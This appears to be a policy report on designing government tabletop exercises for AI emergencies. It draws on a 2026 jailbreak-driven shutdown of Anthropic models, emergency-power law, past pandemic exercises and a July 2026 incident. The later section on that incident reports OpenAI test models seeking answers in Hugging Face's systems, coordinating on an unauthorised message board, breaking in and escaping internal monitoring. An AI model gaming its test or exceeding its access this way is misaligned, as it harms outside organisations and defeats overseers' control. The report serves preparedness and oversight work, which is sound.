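Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used the model, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a simpler account, reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak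 or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused.

Anthropic gave its own reasons the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the letter contained no specific details of the threat, and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. It also said that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases. Nolan reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Semafor that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

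The two sides disagree about what officials asked for. Sacks described a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, while the source at Anthropic described a demand to take it down. Officials made the request by phone, so outsiders have no written version to check.

The public evidence on the jailbreak itself favours Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. These were the company's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with it.

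The evidence about foreign access isn't public, so outsiders can't judge it. Anthropic could have been right about the jailbreak while the government was right to worry about who was using the model.

#### How it ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after they took effect. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls without saying what would trigger this, and that his letter gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

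Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Officials can say this shows a fix was possible all along. Anthropic can reply that the filter took far longer than 90 minutes to build and that it blocks more harmless programming requests for very little gain in safety.

OpenAI responded differently when the White House asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI agreed, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. This doesn't necessarily show that polite requests work, because OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models offline. An exercise that starts with a request should make clear whether the company's players know of such a precedent.

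### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

In June officials thought Anthropic's models had too few restrictions, though earlier in the year the Pentagon had thought they had too many. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract but wouldn't allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

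Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, because the law in that case applies only to an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system, and enforcing contract terms in good faith does neither. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

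Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought it would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

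The company did refuse, but it refused a customer's terms rather than a safety order, and an exercise that treats the two as the same will confuse its players. The dispute is still useful as background. Sacks denied that it had anything to do with the June order, but it can't have made the phone calls easier. Organisers could give both rooms an unresolved contract dispute and see whether anyone brings it up during the safety discussion.

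The courts were also slow. The California ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's declaration and the appeals court's ruling came 206 days after it, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days. A company that obeys an emergency order and sues may win long after the order has ended.

### What governments can compel

The June US export-control order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department can write one quickly, but other developers and the public can't read it, so they learn little about what the government considers dangerous.

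It isn't clear that the law reaches this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps in the department's treatment of a model itself as a controlled item and of use over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress has also been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

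The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. It suits a scenario in which a developer won't lend engineers or computing power better than one in which it won't take down a model, because the Act is mainly for getting things made. The government can also use it to demand information. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to order developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so organisers should check that it is in force on the scenario's date.

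Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

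The bill would have changed the argument in June. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the danger is that a model helps somebody build a cyberweapon, it counts only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available. Anthropic could therefore have used its point about weaker models as a legal defence as well as a complaint. The secretary might still have avoided the test by using export controls and citing espionage, because the bill limits other federal powers only when officials cite an imminent catastrophe.

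The FRONTIER Act isn't law. Trahan was rewriting it in late November and had published a new summary but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

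**The European Union.** Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores these requests, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can remove an American model from the European market, but it can't stop criminals elsewhere from using the model to attack Europe.

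**The United Kingdom.** In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported that Britain had no law written for ordering a frontier developer to hand over information or withdraw a model in an AI emergency. The UK AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with their developers. Ministers can make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but only if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough, and the regulations lapse after 30 days. They didn't use this power even for COVID-19. British players should have to decide whether a suspected danger from a foreign company's model qualifies under the Act, because a real cabinet would lose time arguing over the same question.

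### Objections to emergency powers

One objection is that nobody can plan around secret and unpredictable orders. Five Democratic senators warned in a letter (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) that customers may stop building important services on American models and turn to Chinese ones. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns in June, but asked it for public standards. Officials have a good reason to keep the details of a jailbreak secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria for issuing orders.

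Officials may also be wrong, or may want to punish a company for something else. The former officials in the Pentagon case called the sequence "conclusion first and justification later", because Hegseth announced the decision four days before he made the formal determination. They also feared that developers would drop safeguards the government dislikes. A hearing and a time limit would reduce the risk of abuse, but the limit has to be very short. A 45-day provisional order could have covered all of the June shutdown, and a company could lose many customers in that time.

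Emergency powers could also make developers more secretive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned after the June order that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. This may be the most serious objection, since officials depend on developers for early information. Mandatory incident reports would help, but officials can't demand a report about a problem they don't know about. It might work better to reward early reporting, for example with more time to fix a fault before an order.

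The argument for these powers is that a government that can only ask depends on the company's judgement just when that judgement is in dispute. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. The disagreement is therefore mostly about evidence, time limits and appeals, which players can try out in an afternoon.

### Setting up the exercise

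The example again uses Tamarack and its model Osprey, but nobody has stolen the model. Tamarack released a new version on Monday 10 May 2027. That Thursday evening, a large cloud company tells the Commerce Department that its researchers have got past Osprey's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in hospital software.

The exercise tests whether the government can remove a real danger with the least force necessary, and whether Tamarack can show what is and isn't dangerous before officials lose patience. It needs about four hours and three rooms. The government's players come from the Commerce Department, CISA, an intelligence agency and the White House, with a lawyer to advise them. Tamarack sends a chief executive, a security engineer, a lawyer and a customer manager. The third room holds people who depend on Osprey: a hospital group's head of IT, an official from an allied country's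 cyber agency, and the owner of a small company whose product runs on the model.

#### A ladder from question to court

The government can use more force at each step, but it also has to commit more to paper.

| Step | Scenario time | What the government must write | How Tamarack can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Thursday 13 May, 6 p.m. | The facts it needs, and whom to call | With the facts, or a time by which it will have them |
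| Request | Friday 14 May, 9 a.m. | The action, the deadline and the evidence it can share | Yes, no with a reason, or a counter-offer |
| Order | Friday 14 May, 3 p.m. | The legal basis, the exact restriction and the conditions for lifting it | Obey, obey under protest, or explain why it can't comply as written |
| Court | Monday 17 May, 10 a.m. | Its evidence, including anything only the judge may see | With evidence of the harm and of a less drastic remedy |
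| Lifting | Friday 21 May, 2 p.m. | Whether Tamarack has met the conditions | With commitments, and proof that it can keep them |

Players may skip a step if they write down why. They may also return to a lower step, which officials under pressure easily forget. In June 2026, the source at Anthropic said the phone demand came at 1 p.m., and the order arrived four hours and 21 minutes later, so allowing six hours between request and order is fairly generous.

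Before the order takes effect, Tamarack's engineer reads the draft and has ten minutes to explain what will happen if the company obeys it. If the draft bans foreign nationals, the engineer explains that Tamarack can't identify them and will have to switch Osprey off for everyone. The government can then narrow the order, for example to a list of approved organisations, as the Commerce Department eventually did with Mythos. If officials keep the original wording, they do so knowing that it will cut off American hospitals.

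For the court hearing, a retired judge or a law professor gives each side ten minutes and then rules. If neither is available, the control team can use the questions from a letter that four members of Congress, two from each party, sent to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked whether the government had invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, how long it had then waited, whether other models had the same ability, and who could decide to restore access. Players have to answer from their own notes, which will be hard for a team that never wrote its request down.

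#### Private briefs

Each side gets a brief that the other side doesn't see. Each brief gives its readers sensible reasons for what they want, but leaves out some of the facts.

| Fact | Who knows it at the start | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Three cheaper models can find the same flaws | Tamarack's engineer | The jailbreak is a weak reason for a shutdown |
| A contractor for a foreign army uses Osprey through a reseller | The intelligence agency, from a secret source | Somebody dangerous has access, with or without the jailbreak |
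| Tamarack blocked 40 suspicious accounts at that reseller last week and told nobody | Tamarack's engineer and lawyer | The company's records could confirm the intelligence |
| Tamarack can cut off a single reseller within an hour | Tamarack's engineer | A narrow remedy exists |
| Twelve hospitals are using Osprey to repair their software | Tamarack's customer manager | A full shutdown would leave known flaws open |

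The players in both rooms are arguing about the jailbreak, but the danger is the reseller. If the intelligence official mentions a reseller, even without naming it, Tamarack's engineer will probably recognise the problem. If the engineer mentions the blocked accounts first, the official can ask about them without revealing the source. If both keep quiet, the government may shut down a useful model for a bad reason, and the contractor may switch to one of the cheaper models. This gap in information resembles the one in June 2026, when officials reportedly suspected Chinese access and Anthropic said nobody had raised it.

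The briefs should also limit what each player can agree to. Tamarack's chief executive can pause Osprey for 72 hours but needs the board's approval for a longer pause. Her lawyer advises her not to volunteer anything about the blocked accounts, because the company announces its results next week. The Commerce official has promised the White House an answer by Friday afternoon, and CISA's official wants the hospitals to keep Osprey. These limits cause delays and quarrels within each room, so the control team doesn't have to script them.

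Several forms of non-cooperation now follow from the players' decisions. Tamarack withholds information if its players take the lawyer's advice, disputes the facts because its engineer has good evidence, and can't comply if the order is about nationality. The organisers can also test denial of access by having the government ask for a version of Osprey without safeguards. Tamarack's brief permits this only on the company's own computers, because the company worries about leaks.

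#### When the company is right

At noon on Friday, while the government is waiting for an answer to its request, its own testers report that Tamarack is right and three models already on the market can find the same flaws. Officials now have to drop the request, narrow it or find a better reason. This is harder if the Commerce official has already told the White House that Osprey is uniquely dangerous.

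Both rooms can prepare for this by scoring the jailbreak separately. Otherwise, the players may spend an hour arguing about whether it is "serious". Anthropic has proposed four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. If each room scores every criterion from one to five, the players can see where they disagree. If they disagree on the first criterion, they need tests on other models; if they disagree on the last, they need a search of hacker forums.

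A rough calculation shows why the testers' report matters so much:

expected damage avoided = chance of an attack with Osprey during the pause × share of such attacks that need Osprey × damage from an attack

Suppose a three-day pause costs customers $60 million, an attack would do $1 billion of damage, and officials see a 10% chance that somebody will use Osprey for an attack in those three days. If attackers need Osprey, the pause avoids $100 million of expected damage and is worth its cost. It avoids only $10 million, and isn't worth it, if nine in ten attackers could use another model. These figures are invented, and real players will disagree about all of them. But to do the calculation, officials have to estimate what a shutdown would prevent, not only how bad an attack would be.

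The organisers should run the exercise again with another team and change only the testers' report. This time, the testers conclude that no other model can find the flaws. Tamarack's players begin with the same confidence, but in this run their earlier tests were wrong. If both government teams issue the same order, the evidence probably made no difference to them. If only the second team orders a full shutdown, officials are responding to the facts, and faster testing would be a good investment.

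#### Customers and allies

The players in the third room learn of the incident only when Tamarack or the government tells them. If Osprey goes offline on Friday evening, the hospital group's head of IT starts the weekend with a half-finished repair. She can call either of the other rooms, and note-takers record how long she takes to find someone who can answer her questions.

*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the loss of the two models in June 2026 weakened allies' cyber capabilities. A British member of parliament said that hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5, and a former French prime minister said that others can shut off infrastructure they control. In the exercise, the allied official's cyber agency is using Osprey against an attack in progress and asks Washington for an exemption by midnight. The government's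 players must decide whether they trust the ally and who has the authority to approve the exemption. If they refuse, the control team has a Chinese company offer the ally a free open-weight model.

The small company's owner looks at her contract. Spencer Fane notes that many agreements don't provide for an 18-day suspension, which is longer than the outages for which suppliers give credits but shorter than those that let a customer leave. She can wait, sue or move to another model. Each choice should cause her some loss, and she should tell the other two rooms what she lost before the court hearing, so that the judge can weigh that loss instead of a vague claim about innovation.

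#### When the developer is abroad

When the players are from a European or British government, the organisers keep the same briefs but put Tamarack under American jurisdiction. The US government tells the company not to discuss Osprey's abilities with foreigners, so Tamarack can obey only one of the two governments. EU players can start the Commission's process and threaten a fine, but this may take far longer than a weekend. British players have to find out what their law allows.

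Without an order, the players can still ask domestic companies to block the reseller, warn hospitals about the flaws, and ask American officials to pass on questions. Somebody with experience of the US government should play Washington from a separate brief, because an ally that always says yes would make the exercise pointless. Note-takers should record what the players offer Washington in return, since a request from an ally with useful intelligence is harder to ignore.

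### Why a scripted villain teaches little

The exercise can test whether a clearer request, a shared fact or a narrower order would solve the problem only if Tamarack's chief executive could be swayed by them. If the organisers made him a reckless man who laughs at the evidence and refuses everything, the scene would be lively and the government's players would enjoy defeating him. But they would learn only that force is necessary when nothing else can work, which the organisers had already decided when they wrote the script.

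Writing the developer as a villain also hides the government's mistakes. If the company is wrong about everything, it hardly matters that officials made their demand by phone, misunderstood the jailbreak or forgot about the hospitals. The June 2026 case doesn't fit a story with a villain, because Anthropic obeyed a disputed order the same day and its technical staff met officials almost daily afterwards.

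Some developers may really be defiant, and a government should rehearse for them too. Such a company still needs reasons to refuse, such as an owner who faces bankruptcy if sales stop, or servers in a country that won't enforce the order. Officials can then look for something that would change the owner's mind and, if they find nothing, work out who else could cut off the model. The cloud provider that rents Tamarack its computers is an obvious candidate, and it should get a private brief as well, because it may also refuse.

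## How exercises have compared with the events that followed

Sometimes a real emergency follows an exercise closely enough to show what the organisers got right. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 and the United States rehearsed one in 2019, and COVID-19 reached both countries in January 2020. In July 2026, after two years of exercises on AI emergencies, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a test.

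These comparisons have limits. People remember the exercises that were followed by a disaster and forget the many that were not. Nobody knows how Britain would have coped without its rehearsal. Both pandemic exercises were also much larger than a tabletop, although tabletops helped prepare for each.

### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England, a government health agency, ran Exercise Cygnus for the Department of Health from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (groups of local public services that plan for emergencies). Players worked where they would in a real pandemic, phoned and emailed each other in real time, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Health officials had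 practised in August with a tabletop exercise called Cygnet.

The scenario began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine but didn't have it yet. Starting so late put hospitals, care homes and mortuaries under immediate pressure and gave players no chance to stop the virus from spreading in the first weeks.

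The exercise report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), has four main lessons and 22 detailed ones. It concludes that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Britain had no overview of who would do what, and some plans mentioned organisations that no longer existed. Hospitals intended to move patients into social care, but local responders doubted that the care system could support them. Players also made decisions about matters such as mass burials without evidence of how the public would react.

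In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018 but lacked staff and money, according to *Module 1 report* by Heather Hallett (2024), the former judge who chairs the official COVID-19 inquiry. It didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was moving staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Scotland did somewhat better, with eight incomplete when the pandemic arrived.

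The government gave Parliament a more positive account in October 2020, saying that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). Both accounts may be true, because a department can act on a recommendation without finishing the work. Some of the finished work was useful, including a pandemic flu bill that officials had drafted and ministers could quickly adapt.

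### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion as a series of four events in 2019. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists a tabletop for HHS staff in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a seminar for federal agencies in May, and a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. IEM, a contractor, writes in *Pandemic Data for HHS’s Crimson Contagion Exercise* that the August exercise covered 12 states and all ten HHS regions, and calls it the most extensive functional exercise the department had ever performed. Players received invented case data and had to work out from it how the disease was spreading.

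In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China. The authorities declared a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, when they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. The exercise showed that there was too little money for a severe pandemic, that federal agencies were confused about who was in charge, and that industry couldn't quickly make enough protective equipment. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that a draft assessment had found the country unprepared and that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

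The American evidence is thinner than the British. It relies on a newspaper's account of a draft, while the British evidence includes sworn testimony and a count of unfinished lessons. Congress left a proposed national commission out of the pandemic preparedness law it passed in December 2022. The American government also had much less time to act, since its exercise ended only about four and a half months before the first reports of a new disease in Wuhan, whereas Britain had more than three years after Cygnus. Four and a half months was enough time to settle which agency would lead, but probably not to build mask factories.

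Few outsiders could learn from either exercise before COVID-19. HHS released its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) in September 2020, four months after receiving a formal request for it. British councils run much of the social care that Cygnus had shown to be inadequate, but the association that represents them got the Cygnus report only in 2020, because another body took legal action.

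### Wrong scenarios and unfinished lessons

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Cygnus was about flu, and its players did not practise mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns. But in February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, officials had held a smaller exercise about a disease much more like COVID-19.

Exercise Alice was about MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Players discussed the 2015 outbreak in South Korea, where the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, but the Department of Health never assigned them to anybody. The unfinished actions included a briefing on South Korea's experience and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation.

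The table, based on Hallett's findings, separates what Britain had rehearsed from what it had done.

| What Britain needed in 2020 | Which exercise covered it | State of the work when COVID-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | Cygnus | Officials had a draft bill |
| More capacity in social care | Cygnus | Incomplete |
| A plan for quarantine | Alice | Incomplete |
| Testing on a large scale | Alice, for a much smaller outbreak | Laboratories could handle only small numbers |
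| A lockdown | None | No plan, though ministers had asked for work on keeping non-essential workers at home |

Only the lockdown is a clear case of exercises rehearsing the wrong scenario. Even so, ministers had asked for relevant work in February 2017, after Exercise Cygnus, and officials left it out of the board's plan. Large-scale testing is a mixed case, because the need to expand testing came up in Exercise Alice but nobody asked what would happen with a million cases instead of 50. Britain had already learned the lessons about social care and quarantine but didn't act on them.

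An organiser can correct a narrow scenario by changing the disease, the starting date or the number of cases, but another exercise won't help a department that already knows its social care plan is unfinished. British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly raised testing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity, and Hallett found that exercises and reports had become an end in themselves.

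South Korea prepared much better after its real MERS outbreak. It built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories, and in January 2020 it quickly found and isolated people with COVID-19. A real outbreak probably makes it easier to get money than an exercise does, even when officials draw the same lessons from both. But Britain's mild swine flu pandemic in 2009 left the government with what Hallett called a false sense of security.

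The Covid Inquiry's chair recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, she also wants each government to publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. These deadlines would have made delay after Cygnus more visible, but a government could still publish a plan on time without funding it.

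### When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the models searched the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face for the answers instead of solving the test problems. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 AI agents joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

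The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Staff on call investigated an alert about the models and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | The security team opened an incident, made repairs and later let testing resume |
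| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models | The models broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | The company removed the intruder, began replacing passwords and keys, told law enforcement and published an account |
| 17 July | OpenAI | As a customer, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A new alert led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests |
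| 20 July | Both companies | They compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The company publicly admitted that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | The White House | An official said that the administration was monitoring the incident |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face because it thought it might be a victim. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its own models had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

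After Hugging Face responded, OpenAI's models lost their access to it but continued to attack OpenAI's own network until 19 July. Shutting everything down took time even after the companies had identified the cause. OpenAI reported that it had stopped work involving that family of models by 23 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

### How the incident differed from the exercises

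Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. It could close the hole, rebuild its machines and replace stolen passwords whether the intruder was a criminal, a spy or a faulty AI. This supports preparing "no-regret" actions, but the players in Robot Insurgency had a harder task than Hugging Face because they had to decide whether to mobilise against China.

When Hugging Face wondered publicly which kind of model the attackers had used, it also didn't mention the possibility that a developer's own test had gone wrong. ANSSI's participants had come closer to anticipating this in 2025, when they found it hard to tell an attack from a malfunction. The July incident was both, because models misbehaving in a test carried out a real break-in.

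The companies identified the source by comparing their records, without needing an intelligence agency to do it. This was easier than it would be with a hostile state, because OpenAI had the attacker's files and was willing to share them. A company more afraid of a lawsuit might have waited. An exercise could test this by giving the developer's players the matching password and a lawyer who advises them not to call.

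Exercises usually treat a company as one player or a small team that knows everything in its brief. Inside OpenAI, knowledge didn't reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't understand that either was happening or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff had traced the 27 June alert to the same message board. Organisers could reproduce this by giving an early warning to an engineer outside the crisis room and seeing whether anyone asks her.

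When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face already works with open-weight models, so its staff could switch to one, and they finished in hours what would usually take days. A hospital or a ministry might have no substitute ready, so "the AI provider blocks your request" would make a good inject in their exercises.

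#### Two companies settled the first response

Officials had little visible part in the first week. Hugging Face told law enforcement, but OpenAI's account of its own initial response mentions no government agency. The account lists OpenAI's lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research organisations, Hugging Face and the maker of the affected software. OpenAI had met some government officials at CISA's 2024 exercise, and may have called officials without saying so.

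The two companies reached a friendly arrangement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and Hugging Face joined an OpenAI programme that gives defenders access to its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that this left open who would bear the cost next time. The arrangement might have been harder to reach if Hugging Face had lost customers' data, or if the models had entered a hospital's systems. An exercise about a similar break-in should include a victim that doesn't want to partner with the developer.

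#### Governments came later

On 23 July a White House official said only that the administration was monitoring the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch*. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and a House of Representatives cybersecurity panel asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing (stol.it's *KI-Hacks*, in German), by which time the companies had contained the break-in.

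The administration had acted faster in June, when it forced Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. This time, OpenAI had already stopped the tests when the public learned about them, so officials had nothing obvious left to order. Nobody had died, so the incident might never have reached the cabinet-level meeting at which RAND's exercises begin.

California's reporting law didn't get the state involved earlier. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency services office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered existing reporting laws. Since 700 AI agents could break into another company without clearly crossing a legal threshold, exercise designers shouldn't assume that a government will automatically hear about such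 an event.

Congress acted even more slowly. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that dozens of public interest groups called for an investigation at the end of July. Senator Josh Hawley opened one in September. After a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised further inquiries starting in January, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

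The main question at these hearings was who should be liable. Johnson notes that the federal computer crime law requires intent, and in many of the reported cases no person had asked an AI agent to break into anything. One witness, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, replied that people had designed the test environments and started the runs, so the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care. Exercises about a rogue AI often end when players identify it, but in July identifying the AI started a legal argument with a known company.

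### Corrections to the first accounts

Organisers who wrote a scenario from the first week's news would have copied several mistakes. OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later the company corrected this to a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August it added that this prototype had driven most of the attack and was similar in scale to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The correction matters for policy because a rule that requires tests only before a public release might never cover a model that stays inside the company.

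The first disclosure also said that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the activity. The July alert was internal, but it came three days after Hugging Face had published its account, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had missed signs since May. A reader in July would have thought OpenAI's monitoring worked better than it did.

The number of victims also changed. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had used four accounts on four other services as part of the incident. Hugging Face first implied that Modal, a cloud company, had been hacked, then corrected this. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had exploited an unprotected program belonging to one of Modal's customers. Players who must name every affected company on the first day will probably get the list wrong, and they should practise correcting it.

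Some errors lasted into December, when Johnson wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, two models were involved, both OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three other companies in separate tests, and people seem to have conflated the incidents when retelling them.

Even the August reports may not be final. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its models had behaved. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley accused OpenAI of giving them too little information and of leaving important details out of its own report. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account. Most of the evidence is on OpenAI's computers, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. An after-action report on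 an exercise has an advantage here because the organisers know what happened in their scenario.

### What research on exercises has measured

Research on exercises in health care and cybersecurity mostly measures what participants know and how confident they feel. Researchers typically give them a questionnaire before the exercise and another shortly afterwards. The results are usually positive, but researchers seldom measure whether the same people perform better in a later emergency. This is hard to measure because emergencies are rare, staff change jobs, and organisations rarely keep an untrained group for comparison.

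The Department of Health evaluated Cygnus in a similar way. Its report, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), aimed to capture what players, observers and planners had learned. They can identify missing plans but can't know whether they would handle the next pandemic better, and after spending three days on an exercise, they may want to believe it was worthwhile.

Staff who correctly judge that they can handle one task can still overestimate their ability to handle a larger one. In a 2015 exercise on Ebola, English hospitals were confident they could absorb one patient but found serious problems when they considered several at once. Asking staff only whether they felt ready for Ebola would not have revealed this difference.

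Response times are a better measure. After the July break-in, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. A false alarm on a Sunday would test this. OpenAI could measure how long its staff take to connect a new alert with an old one. In the real incident, 23 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery that OpenAI's models were involved.

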